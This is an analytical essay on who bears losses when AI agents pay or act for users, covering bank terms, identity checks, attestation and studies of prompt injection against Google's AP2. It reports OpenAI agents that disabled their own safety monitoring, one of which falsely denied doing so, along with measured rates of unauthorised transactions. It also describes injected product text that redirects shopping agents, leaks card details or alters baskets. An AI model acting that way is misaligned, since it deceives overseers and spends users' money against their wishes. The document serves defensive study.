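Liability is hard to assign when hidden text causes an agent to send money, because the fraudster never had the password and the agent did. A bank would say that the agent initiated the transfer with access the consumer had given it, while the consumer would say that the fraudster initiated it and used the agent as a tool. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a court might instead treat the company behind the agent as the person who initiated the transfer, or treat the agent as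 the consumer's own software. Lawyers expect such questions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Who bears the loss can also depend on which card the agent used. A separate law for credit cards lets a customer dispute a charge for goods she didn't accept, but Regulation E has no such ground for debit cards. A panel discussed this difference at a banking conference in November, where a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would put the cost on the company best able to improve the agent, though the instructions would first have to be clear.

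### The shirt that nobody meant to buy

Proving what a user told an agent to do can be difficult. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it. When the user challenges the charge, each company produces a record that may be accurate: the retailer's shows that the order came through her account, the agent provider's shows her instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge.

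They still don't settle the dispute, because nothing connects the charge to that instruction. The user might have sent the agent a second request an hour later, this time to buy a shirt. The agent might also hold an access token she approved weeks ago that still permits checkout. The retailer sees a valid token and fills the order without seeing the words "do not buy it", which stay inside the provider's system.

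Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, proposes giving each task a random reference that appears in every company's records. The provider turns the user's request into limits that a machine can check, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. The user approves them, and the provider signs a record that links her account, the agent, the task and the limits. The retailer checks that record before taking the order and refuses to sell the shirt because the record allows no purchase. Each company keeps its part of the history in a form that reveals later changes. EMVCo's proposed Intent Services would share some of this information among the parties to a card payment.

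Good records make a liability rule easier to apply, but they can't replace one. If the retailer had skipped the check, the linked records would show that the user had forbidden the purchase and that the retailer had sold her the shirt anyway. Somebody would still have to decide whether the retailer, the provider or the payment service should refund the $30. Luitel makes the same point about AP2, which can show what the user approved but does not determine who bears the loss.

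On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which addresses part of this problem. It would generally require agents authorised to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify protocols or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records. Luitel notes that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking different companies' records, which the shirt case needs. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends at the start of January 2027, it will lapse and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

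### What banks did in autumn 2026

American banks acted without waiting for Congress. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents," he told investors (Hong, 2026). A spokesperson said JPMorgan still supported data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect to accounts without the customer's password.

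Citigroup and Bank of America took similar positions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Citi lets customers give some open banking providers read-only access but doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. Bank of America will keep its restrictions until it has protocols that establish who is ultimately liable for payments an AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

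The banks have another reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing. Paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The banks would therefore gain from the restrictions even if agents were perfectly safe, though this doesn't make the security concern false.

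In November, several banks used their terms of service to assign responsibility for AI agents' actions. Citi's new terms treat an outside agent's actions as the customer's own and hold the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Wells Fargo also told customers that they were responsible for how their agents handled their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

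Such terms may bind consumers less than they appear to. A bank's agreement can't waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and under the commentary to Regulation E, a consumer's negligence can't be used to increase her liability. Citi's terms therefore can't make a hacker's transfer authorised if the regulation treats it as unauthorised. The terms matter more where the regulation is unclear, and they may discourage customers from making claims.

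Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions on access, Albu reports, although they thought the law might need clarifying. But by early December they were reportedly examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

The banks' behaviour suggests that liability doesn't always produce better checks. A bank that fears a loss can refuse the business, or pass the loss to a customer who can do little about it. In the £640 example, the bank could avoid paying for the 2p check by making the customer bear the loss under its terms. Liability improves checks only if the law stops a company from contracting out of the loss, as Congress did with credit cards, and if the company would rather serve agents safely than exclude them.

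### Leaked records and deleted files

Payments are an easy case for liability because a refund restores what the customer lost. But agents also send emails and delete files, which can cause harm that money can't undo. For example, hidden text could make an agent send a clinic's patient records to a stranger, or an agent could delete the only copy of a decade of research. A court could award damages, but that wouldn't make the records private again or restore the data.

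Supporters can reply that liability is mainly meant to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for deleted files has a reason to keep backups, or to hold each deletion for 30 days before making it permanent. If it also expects to pay for leaks, it has a reason to bar an agent that reads patient records from emailing strangers. Courts already award damages for injuries that money cannot undo, and drivers take more care as a result. Wagman adds that once the law has assigned a risk, insurers can price it.

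This reply holds only if the victims find out, sue and collect. A patient may never learn that her records leaked, or may be unable to show which of several leaks led to the misuse of her identity. The agent's developer may also be too small to pay. If a company has £1 million and its agent could cause £50 million of harm, the company can lose at most £1 million, so it has too little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help when developers can't pay, but not when nobody traces the harm.

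For those actions, it makes more sense to require a particular check in advance, as the EU did when it required dynamic linking for payments. Luitel suggests that releasing medical records could trigger fresh confirmation from the user, just as a bank transfer could. A rule could also require software to make deletions reversible for a time, so that users could undo some losses that would otherwise be permanent.

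## How much a verified identity says about an action

A rule that requires a check before an agent sends money or releases records has to specify what the agent must prove. Part of the disagreement over what to require is about how much a bank lowers the probability of a bad request, meaning one the principal didn't want, by confirming that the request comes from the agent it claims to come from. The reduction depends mostly on who sends the bad requests.

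### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests from agents, of which 100 are bad. Impostors send 60 of these, and genuine agents misled by hidden text, like the agent that paid the £640 invoice, send the other 40. Assume the bank's identity check stops 95% of impostors and never refuses an honest request. This assumption favours the check, since real checks sometimes lock out real customers.

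The check stops 57 impostors and misses three, perhaps because they have stolen valid credentials. It lets through all 40 misled agents because they are who they claim to be. That leaves the bank with 43 bad requests out of 9,943, so the bad share falls from 1% to 0.43%.

If impostors send only 20 of the 100 bad requests, the same check still stops 19 of those 20. That leaves 81 bad requests out of 9,981, or 0.81%.

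| Bad requests from impostors | Bad requests from genuine agents | Requests stopped | Bad share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 95 | 0.05% |
| 60 | 40 | 57 | 0.43% |
| 20 | 80 | 19 | 0.81% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00% |

In general, if a share $b$ of requests is bad, impostors send a share $m$ of those, and the check stops a share $d$ of impostors, the bad share afterwards is

$$\frac{b\,(1 - md)}{1 - b\,md}$$

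Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by asking how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. An honest agent always passes this check, and an impostor passes 5% of the time:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{impostor})} = \frac{1}{0.05} = 20 \qquad \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misled})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

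Passing the identity check is strong evidence that the sender isn't an impostor. With 60 impostors, honest requests outnumber theirs by 165 to 1 before the check and by 3,300 to 1 after it. But passing doesn't help show whether somebody has misled a genuine agent, because honest requests outnumber those of misled agents by about 248 to 1 both before and after the check.

Failing the check is much more informative than passing it. No honest request fails in this example, so the bank can safely refuse any request that does. An identity check therefore gives much stronger grounds for refusing a request than for approving one.

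A bank with no identity check would stop 57 of the 100 bad requests by adding one. Improving the check from 95% to 100% would stop only three more and reduce the bad share from 0.43% to 0.40%. A separate check that caught one misled agent in ten would stop four.

These figures also assume that attackers don't change their methods. Schneier predicted in 2005 that they would. If 30 of the 57 blocked impostors started sending fraudulent invoices to genuine agents instead, and all 30 succeeded, there would be 73 bad requests and the bad share would rise to 0.73%.

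To find the misled agents, the bank needs evidence that differs between their requests and honest ones, such as whether the firm has paid the account before. Suppose 40 of the 43 remaining bad requests go to new accounts, as do 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. If the bank holds all 238 for review, about one in six will be bad, and somebody will have to deal with the 198 honest payments. Of the 9,705 requests the bank lets through, only three, or 0.03%, will be bad.

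### What an agent's identity refers to

The arithmetic takes for granted that a bank can tell what counts as the same agent. Suppose the small firm's bank approves its invoice agent on Monday and recognises it by its key. During the week:

- On Tuesday, the company that operates the agent switches to a newer model. The model has different weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text.
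- On Wednesday, the operator rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task.
- On Thursday, the owner gives the agent a tool for editing supplier records.
- On Friday, the agent reads a fraudulent invoice and saves the wrong account number in its memory.

The bank's check still passes on Friday because the key and the operator are the same as on Monday, even though almost everything that determines how the agent behaves has changed.

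What should count as an agent's identity depends on the purpose of identifying it. A bank needs to know the operator to find a company to hold responsible, and the key to cut off access. It needs to know the weights, system prompt, tools, memory and whatever the agent is about to read to predict what the agent will do. The directories and signed requests that card networks use mainly establish the key and the operator, so they are better suited to accountability than to prediction.

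This weakens one argument for stable identities, which is that they let an agent build a track record. If the invoice agent made 500 correct payments before Tuesday, it made them using a different model. The record is still evidence of how carefully the operator works, but it is weaker evidence that the next payment will be correct.

Identifying an agent by its weights alone wouldn't work either, because thousands of customers may have agents that run on the same model, and the bank has to know whose agent is asking for money. If an agent keeps notes, a fingerprint of everything, including its memory, would change with almost every task. It would change whether the agent had saved the fraudster's account number or noted that an honest supplier had moved offices.

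### What attestation can establish

Attestation goes further than a key because it provides evidence of the software itself. In a common design, a small trusted component computes a hash of each piece of software before the machine runs it. A security chip combines the hashes into a running value:

$$r_i = H(r_{i-1}, H(s_i))$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th piece of software and $r_i$ is the value after the chip has recorded it. Software can add to this value but can't set it directly, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the record of what started earlier. When the bank wants to check the machine, it sends a new random number, $n$, and the chip returns

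$$\mathrm{Sign}_z(r, n)$$

where $r$ is the latest running value and $z$ is a private key that stays inside the chip. The bank confirms that the signature comes from a chip it trusts, that $n$ is the number it just sent, and that $r$ is the value the approved software would produce. If somebody has changed a single line of the measured software, $r$ will be different.

Attestation is very useful for a fixed program. A payroll program, for example, might pay staff from a fixed list on the last day of each month. An auditor can read the code and establish that it never pays an account outside the list, whatever arrives by email. Attestation then shows the bank that the machine is running the audited program, so the auditor's conclusion applies to the payments the bank receives from it.

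The invoice agent's weights, system prompt and list of tools are also files, and the operator could include all of them in the measurement. The agent's order, though, depends on something else as well:

$$\text{order} = f(w, u, x)$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $u$ is the system prompt and tools, and $x$ is the text the agent reads while it works. Many agents also choose their words partly at random, which adds variation. Attestation can confirm $w$ and $u$, but a fraudster can write part of $x$.

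Ordinary programs read strangers' text too, and some of them mishandle it, as SQL injection shows. But an auditor can follow an email's text through the payroll program's code and see beforehand that it never reaches the payment step. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights and work out which invoices would make it pay the wrong account. Attestation shows that the model is the one somebody tested, so it gives about as much assurance as those tests do.

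Attestation also has some practical gaps. The measurement describes software when the machine loads it, so a change to the agent's memory on Friday does not change $r$ unless the operator measures the memory again. Many firms also run only a small program that sends text to a model on another company's servers. Attesting the firm's machine would cover only that program, and the model's provider would have to attest its own machines separately.

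Knowing which model an agent runs on helps a bank estimate the agent's average risk, because some models resist hidden text much better than others. The bank could set lower limits for agents on weaker models, or refuse them. Suppose 36 of the 40 misled agents in the example use an old model that also accounts for half of the honest requests. If the bank refused that model, it would block 36 bad requests and 4,950 honest ones.

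A bank that checks only an agent's key learns nothing about whether the agent has been misled. If the check reveals the agent's model, the bank learns something about such agents in general, but not about the specific action in front of it.

An average can also mislead when attackers can keep trying. If each fraudulent invoice has an independent 1% chance of success, a fraudster who sends 100 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

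### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. In its first account, *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, Binance said that an attacker may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals, and that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key.

Binance released a longer report on 3 November. The attackers began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

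In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a director of a nonexistent company interviewed him several times and asked him to download a coding test, which contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals from Binance's wallets.

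The hackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes. Funds were still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Greig reports that Binance lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access and authorisations.

If Binance's account is right, the thieves used employees' credentials to get a legitimate service to sign withdrawals that Binance didn't want, so they didn't need to steal the wallets' keys. A stronger login might not have stopped them, because they controlled the employees' computers and could have waited for somebody to log in, as the browser malware did in the £500 example.

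In the terms of the example, these thieves were impostors who got past the check. The theft is good evidence that patient attackers can do this, and that one success can be worth more than thousands of ordinary frauds. It is weaker evidence that checking each withdrawal would have saved the money, because Binance lists "an advanced transaction-authorisation method" among the attackers' techniques, and they may have defeated a check on withdrawals too. The company's repairs cover both identity and transaction checks, with tighter controls on devices, stronger risk controls on the wallet service and more monitoring for unusual behaviour.

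Much less is public about the AI tool. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", and the press accounts place it in the events of 20 October. They don't name the tool or explain how the attackers used it, and Binance's notice of 30 October doesn't mention it. Several explanations would fit:

- The attackers used the engineer's access to give the tool orders. That would be impersonation, and a better identity check might have stopped it.
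- They put text where the tool would read it. In that case, the tool would have been a genuine agent with altered instructions.
- They replaced the tool with a malicious copy, which is the kind of change attestation can detect. Greig reports that the attackers had gained the ability to swap legitimate tools for malicious ones, but not that they swapped this one.

Citing the theft as a case of prompt injection would therefore be a mistake. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's own AI was the only new element. Segal considers the other steps conventional, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "none of it required a model". If the permission was too broad, authorisation failed as well as authentication.

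*Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance has since hired three security firms, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its procedures. A published finding on what the tool was allowed to do, who gave it instructions and what it had read beforehand would show which explanation is right.

### When nobody has altered the instructions

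An agent can also do something its principal didn't want even without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

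No identity check would have caught this. These were OpenAI's own agents, and attestation would have shown the correct weights, system prompt and tools. Keeping untrusted documents away from the agents wouldn't have helped either, because they misread their principal's own instruction. A rule outside the agents' control that required separate approval for any change to monitoring might have worked.

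Among the 10,000 requests, cases like these belong with the 40 from genuine agents because they always pass the identity check. They show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. Two failures in 1,000 comparable tasks would be alarming, whereas two in ten million might matter less than ordinary human error. Calculating a rate would require OpenAI to publish how many tasks gave its agents a similar opportunity and how thoroughly it searched for failures.

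### Data that would settle the question

Individual cases can't show what share of bad requests comes from impostors, because companies and reporters pick out large or strange incidents and pass over routine thefts with a copied API key.

A better source would be a record of every unwanted action by agents at a group of banks or other services. For each action, investigators would establish whether somebody had copied a credential, whether the genuine agent made the request, and whether outside text had changed its instructions. They would also need the total number of requests, the number each check refused, and the amounts at stake. The amounts matter because one withdrawal can outweigh every other loss.

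No single company holds all of this, so the bank and the agent's operator would have to match their records, perhaps using the shared task reference that Luitel proposes.

Even then, the figures would probably overstate the share of bad requests that come from impostors. A bank can count every login it refuses, but a payment from a misled agent looks normal until somebody complains. If the bank in the example identified all 60 impostors but only 20 of the 40 misled agents, it would attribute 75% of bad requests to impostors instead of 60%.

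Random audits would reduce this bias. The bank could call the principals behind a random sample of requests that passed its checks and ask whether they had wanted those requests. The sample would need to be large, because if 0.43% of these requests were bad, 1,000 calls would find only about four bad ones, too few to say much about their causes, and 10,000 calls would find about 43.

A bank that knew what share of its bad requests came from impostors and what share from misled agents could decide which to spend more on stopping. If impostors send 60 of every 100 bad requests and misled agents send the other 40, stopping an extra 1% of impostors prevents 0.6 bad requests, while stopping an extra 1% of misled agents prevents 0.4. If impostors send only 20, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. When the two improvements cost the same, stopping more impostors is the better choice if they send more than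 half of the bad requests, and stopping more misled agents is better if impostors send less than half.

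## How far signed limits contain a misled agent

To stop misled agents, a bank needs a check that still works after the deception. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on limits that the user signs in advance. Three research teams attacked the protocol in 2026, and their results show which losses these limits contain.

### What a $100 limit guarantees

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes and signs a limit of $100. A suitable pair costs $60, but text on the shop's page persuades the agent to buy a $95 pair. Both prices are under $100, so the limit doesn't block the more expensive pair, and the user pays $35 more than she needed to.

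Let $B$ be the limit, $p$ the price of the cheapest pair that would have satisfied her, and $q$ the price the agent pays. The check ensures that $q \le B$, so

$$q - p \le B - p$$

In this case, the excess can't be more than $40, whatever the shop writes and however easily it fools the model. This holds only if somebody other than the agent enforces the limit, the agent can use it only once, and the user gets shoes she can wear. If the agent buys the wrong size or the shop never sends anything, she could lose the full $100 unless she gets a refund.

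A tighter limit reduces the possible overpayment, but the user often has to sign it before she knows the price. A limit of $65 would cap the excess at $5 if the suitable pair still cost $60. If the price had risen to $70, the agent would have to ask her for a new approval or buy nothing. A user who will be out of reach and really wants the shoes has a reason to sign a looser limit, which lets a dishonest shop overcharge her by more.

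The limit also applies to each user separately, so a shop that steered 10,000 users to the $95 pair would collect an extra $350,000 without exceeding anybody's limit.

### How easily a shop can mislead the agent

Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, seem to be the first to publish prompt injection attacks on AP2. They built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. Posing as a merchant, they added text to one product's description that claimed a brand partnership and told the merchant's agent to rank that product first. The agent consistently did so, even though other shoes were better for outdoor use, and made up a reason why the product suited the user. In a second attack, a dishonest user's text made the system reveal another user's data.

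These results show that the attacks can work but not how often, because the study covered only ten trials of one task on one model, as Louck and colleagues point out. An agent that ranks a product first also hasn't yet bought it.

Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test. They used AP2's published sample code unchanged, swapped different models into it, and filled its wallet with the details of 51 fictional users. The user was honest, but a dishonest shop could write whatever it liked in its product descriptions. They tried three attacks:

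- A credential attack tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods.
- A basket attack makes the agent accept a basket that differs from what the shop displayed, such as one with an extra item, a higher price or a different payee.
- A selection attack gives the agent a false reason to choose a more expensive product, such as a claim that the cheaper one has been discontinued. It contains no instruction.

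The table shows results for the small models associated with AP2's sample agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor.

| Attack | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Basket | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| Selection | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63% to 81% |

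The selection attack succeeded in only 23.3% of trials on the older model, so the newer one was easier to mislead in this way.

Louck and colleagues obtained the rates for the first two attacks by rewriting the text over three rounds. The success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the credential attack, and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the basket attack. These rates therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than the effect of a typical dishonest listing. The selection attack counts as a success when the agent recommends the more expensive product, but a user who is present could still reject the recommendation.

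The sample agent in these tests serves users who are present, and it creates mandates with no constraints, so the rates measure how often a shop misleads the agent, not how often a signed limit fails.

The selection attack also works outside AP2. When Louck and colleagues pasted a false product claim into Google's consumer assistant, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It recommended that product in none of the 12 trials where the page omitted the claim. The assistant seems to filter text from the user's chat more strictly than text it fetches itself, which is a problem because product descriptions arrive as fetched text.

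### Which losses the limits stop

AP2's other sample agent, for users who are absent, does set a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues tested these limits on the outcomes of attacks that had already succeeded against 27 models. In each attack, the shop had stated a false fact about the purchase. The table shows the results of AP2's own checks on these outcomes.

| Result of the false claim | Successful attacks | Effect of the limits |
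|---|---|---|
| Money redirected to another payee | 634 | The payee list stops all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the displayed price stops all of them |
| Extra item added, with the total still at the displayed amount | 597 | The ceiling stops none of them |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | A tight ceiling stops all of them, but a generous budget lets them through |

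The payee list and the ceiling worked as AP2's designers intended, stopping every payment that broke a limit even though the shop had already fooled the model. AP2's constraint on items should also catch the extra items, because it requires quantities to match exactly, but the test covered only payees and amounts. The test also applied the checks to recorded outcomes, and Louck and colleagues have not yet run the selection attack from start to finish against the agent that sets limits.

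A spending limit can't stop the credential attack or cap its harm, because disclosing card details doesn't spend any money. The agent also looks up payment methods before it has a basket, so there is no mandate to check yet. The leak in these tests was a label for another customer's card, such as its type and last four digits, rather than the full number.

### A limit that the shop helped to write

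The limit also has to come from the user. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated how a shop can influence it as part of a broader security analysis that identified 48 threats to AP2. They scored each threat by averaging a standard software severity score, $v$, with a score for risks specific to agents, $g$, and reducing the result slightly because nobody had yet seen the attacks in real use:

$$\text{score} = 0.97 \times \frac{v + g}{2}$$

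Text that misleads an agent before anybody signs scores 7.2, based on a $v$ of 8.3 and a $g$ of 6.5. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and eight of the 48 threats scored in that range in at least one of the system designs considered. A slightly different judgement could have moved this threat below 7.0, although eight outside raters agreed with the original bands in 111 of 120 ratings. The scores rank threats and don't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

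Five demonstrations covered the eight threats rated high. Several did not involve persuading an agent to overspend. In one, an attacker advertised a web address that differed from the genuine AP2 address by a single character, and a careless agent fell back to an older version of the protocol with weaker protection against repeated payments. In another, a thief with a stolen card ran the shopping agent himself and wrote in an unsigned field that the purchase was low-risk, so the payment companies skipped the extra check on the cardholder. A spending limit wouldn't prevent either attack, and in the second the thief could choose the limit.

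The $80 camera is the demonstration that bears most directly on limits. The user had asked for a camera at no more than $50. Three things then went wrong:

1. The shopping system used a language model to compare each draft mandate with the user's request. A software update loosened that model's instructions, so it accepted differences that seemed justified.
2. The shop's catalogue claimed that a $50 purchase might need authorisation for up to $80.
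3. The shop's pricing tool returned a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent copied the range into the draft mandate and left out the list of payees.

The display showed the user that the ceiling was $80 and that payees were not restricted, and described both as allowances for checkout. She signed, and the shop then charged $80 for the camera.

The limit would have stopped the agent from spending $81, but it protected the user much less because the shop had effectively chosen the value of $B$. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, not a model, reject any ceiling above the user's own figure. The display should also show the exact maximum and make it clear when there is no list of payees. The check on the ceiling works only if the system gets the user's figure without asking the misled agent for it. The user could type "50" into a box on the trusted display, much as a bank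 customer keys the payee's account number into a separate device.

The demonstration shows that this chain of failures is possible, but not how common it would be. Aviv and colleagues also didn't measure the effects on card networks and issuers, whose own fraud checks might stop some of these payments.

### Checking the basket against the display

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which uses a different check for each of their three attacks. Its main checks are ordinary code, so persuasive text has no effect on them.

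A-VIP stops the credential attack by preventing the agent from naming a customer. The agent sends only a session number, and the credential provider identifies the customer from the login. The provider returns a token that works once, for one merchant and one basket, and expires within minutes. Hidden text can still contain an instruction to look up somebody else's cards, but the agent can't make that request. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the provider could also stop the leak with a simpler rule, by refusing any lookup for a customer other than the one logged in. Their token has the further advantage that another merchant can't use it.

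For the basket attack, A-VIP records each product's identifier, price and currency when the shop displays it. It later accepts the signed basket only if:

- every item appears in that record at the same price
- the quantity is no more than the user asked for
- the currency is one that the shop displayed
- the total equals the sum of the lines

The payee must also be the merchant that displayed the product. If a shop displays a camera at $49 but puts it in the basket at $54, A-VIP rejects the basket. Taxes, shipping and discounts can appear as separate lines if the shop displayed them or the user authorised them.

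These checks caught all seven kinds of altered basket in the tests, and Louck and colleagues report no false alarms. That is plausible because the code compares numbers and identifiers instead of judging whether a description sounds suspicious. However, the absence of false alarms depends on what counts as one. If an honest shop raised its price from $49 to $52 between display and checkout, A-VIP would reject the basket, and the agent would need a fresh listing. The defence also relies on the shopping agent to record the display honestly, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. A safer version would have ordinary code keep the record where the model can't change it.

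A-VIP also includes a much less reliable scanner that looks for suspicious text. When language models rewrote the attacks to get past it, 79% of the basket instructions and 17% of the credential instructions succeeded. The scanner also wrongly blocked 12% of 50 difficult but harmless texts. Louck and colleagues therefore treat it as a secondary measure.

The basket checks can't detect the selection attack. Suppose a shop displays one camera at $60 and another at $95, and falsely claims that it can no longer supply the cheaper one, so the agent puts the $95 camera in the basket. The shop did display that camera at that price, and the total is correct. The lie is about the $60 camera, which isn't in the basket, and no signed record shows whether it was in stock. A-VIP's checks accepted all 68 baskets that the attack produced.

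If the user hasn't set a budget, A-VIP therefore asks her to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting her stated requirements. This rule flagged all 68 baskets. It also flagged all 16 honest requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice and the user had given no budget, but none of the eight in which she had given one.

Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing the protection. That is true only if the promoted product costs more than the budget. The $95 pair of running shoes is within the user's $100 budget, so A-VIP would let the agent buy it without asking her. A rule that required confirmation whenever the price was, say, $20 above the cheapest match would catch this purchase, but people who wanted the better shoes would also have to answer more questions.

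### Intentions that don't fit in a mandate

If the user knows exactly which product she wants, she can protect herself from the selection attack by signing a mandate that specifies its catalogue number. The agent then can't substitute another product. A false claim about stock could make the agent give up, but not buy something else.

But people often use a shopping agent because they want help choosing. The user in Debi and Zhu's test wanted shoes for playing outdoors. To turn that into a constraint, somebody would have to decide which shoes qualify. The user may also care how long the shoes last, how they look and whether she can return them, but not mention any of this until the agent gets it wrong. She depends on the agent's judgement for whatever she can't put into the mandate, and the dishonest shop is trying to influence that judgement.

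She might sign a rule instead, such as "buy the cheapest suitable pair that is in stock". Code can find the lowest price, but it needs a list of which pairs are suitable and in stock, and that information may come from the shop. If the shop signed its claim about stock, she would have evidence in a later dispute, but the signature wouldn't make the claim true.

Sometimes the system can test the claim. If one shop says another shop's $60 pair has sold out, software can ask the other shop for a signed checkout. If it gets one, the pair is probably available. This doesn't work if both pairs belong to the dishonest shop, which can refuse to sell the cheaper pair. The agent then has to decide whether the more expensive pair is still worth buying, possibly without instructions from the user.

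Incomplete instructions also cause unwanted payments, even when nobody is lying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to complete it. The table shows how often the models made unauthorised transactions, with and without a written policy on when to ask for approval.

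| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so rates in ordinary use should be lower. The policy helped the older model much more, perhaps because Astra had already learned to be careful with consequential actions. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of about one in 23. A spending limit would cap the cost of such mistakes without anyone having to predict what the agent would misunderstand.

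### Models that question the claim

Some models are much harder to mislead than others. The table gives the success rate of the selection attack on several of the models that Louck and colleagues tested.

| Model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.1% |
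| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.2% |

All 17 Google models had rates between 23.3% and 73.3%, and the large Pro models did no better than many of the small ones. Opus 5 usually declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, or suggested a third option. Given the number of trials, its true rate could be as high as 6.5%, but it is clearly much lower than the others. In a related test with 32 scenarios, the shop's false claim never worked on Opus 5, worked in 3.1% of trials on Moonshot's Kimi K3, and worked every time on the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview.

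A resistant model makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a signed limit caps the loss if it does. Suppose a dishonest shop tries to get the agent to buy $95 running shoes instead of the $60 pair the user wants. With a weaker model that is fooled 73.3% of the time, the user overspends by an average of $25.66 per attempt. With a stronger model that is fooled 1.2% of the time, the average is 42 cents. If she lowers her signed limit from $100 to $70, she can overspend by at most $10, so the average with the weaker model falls to $7.33 or less. The stronger model helps more in this example, but the limit still holds if attackers later find text that fools the model.

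Developers' own tests also show rapid progress against hidden instructions. Using 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card lists a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which was reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

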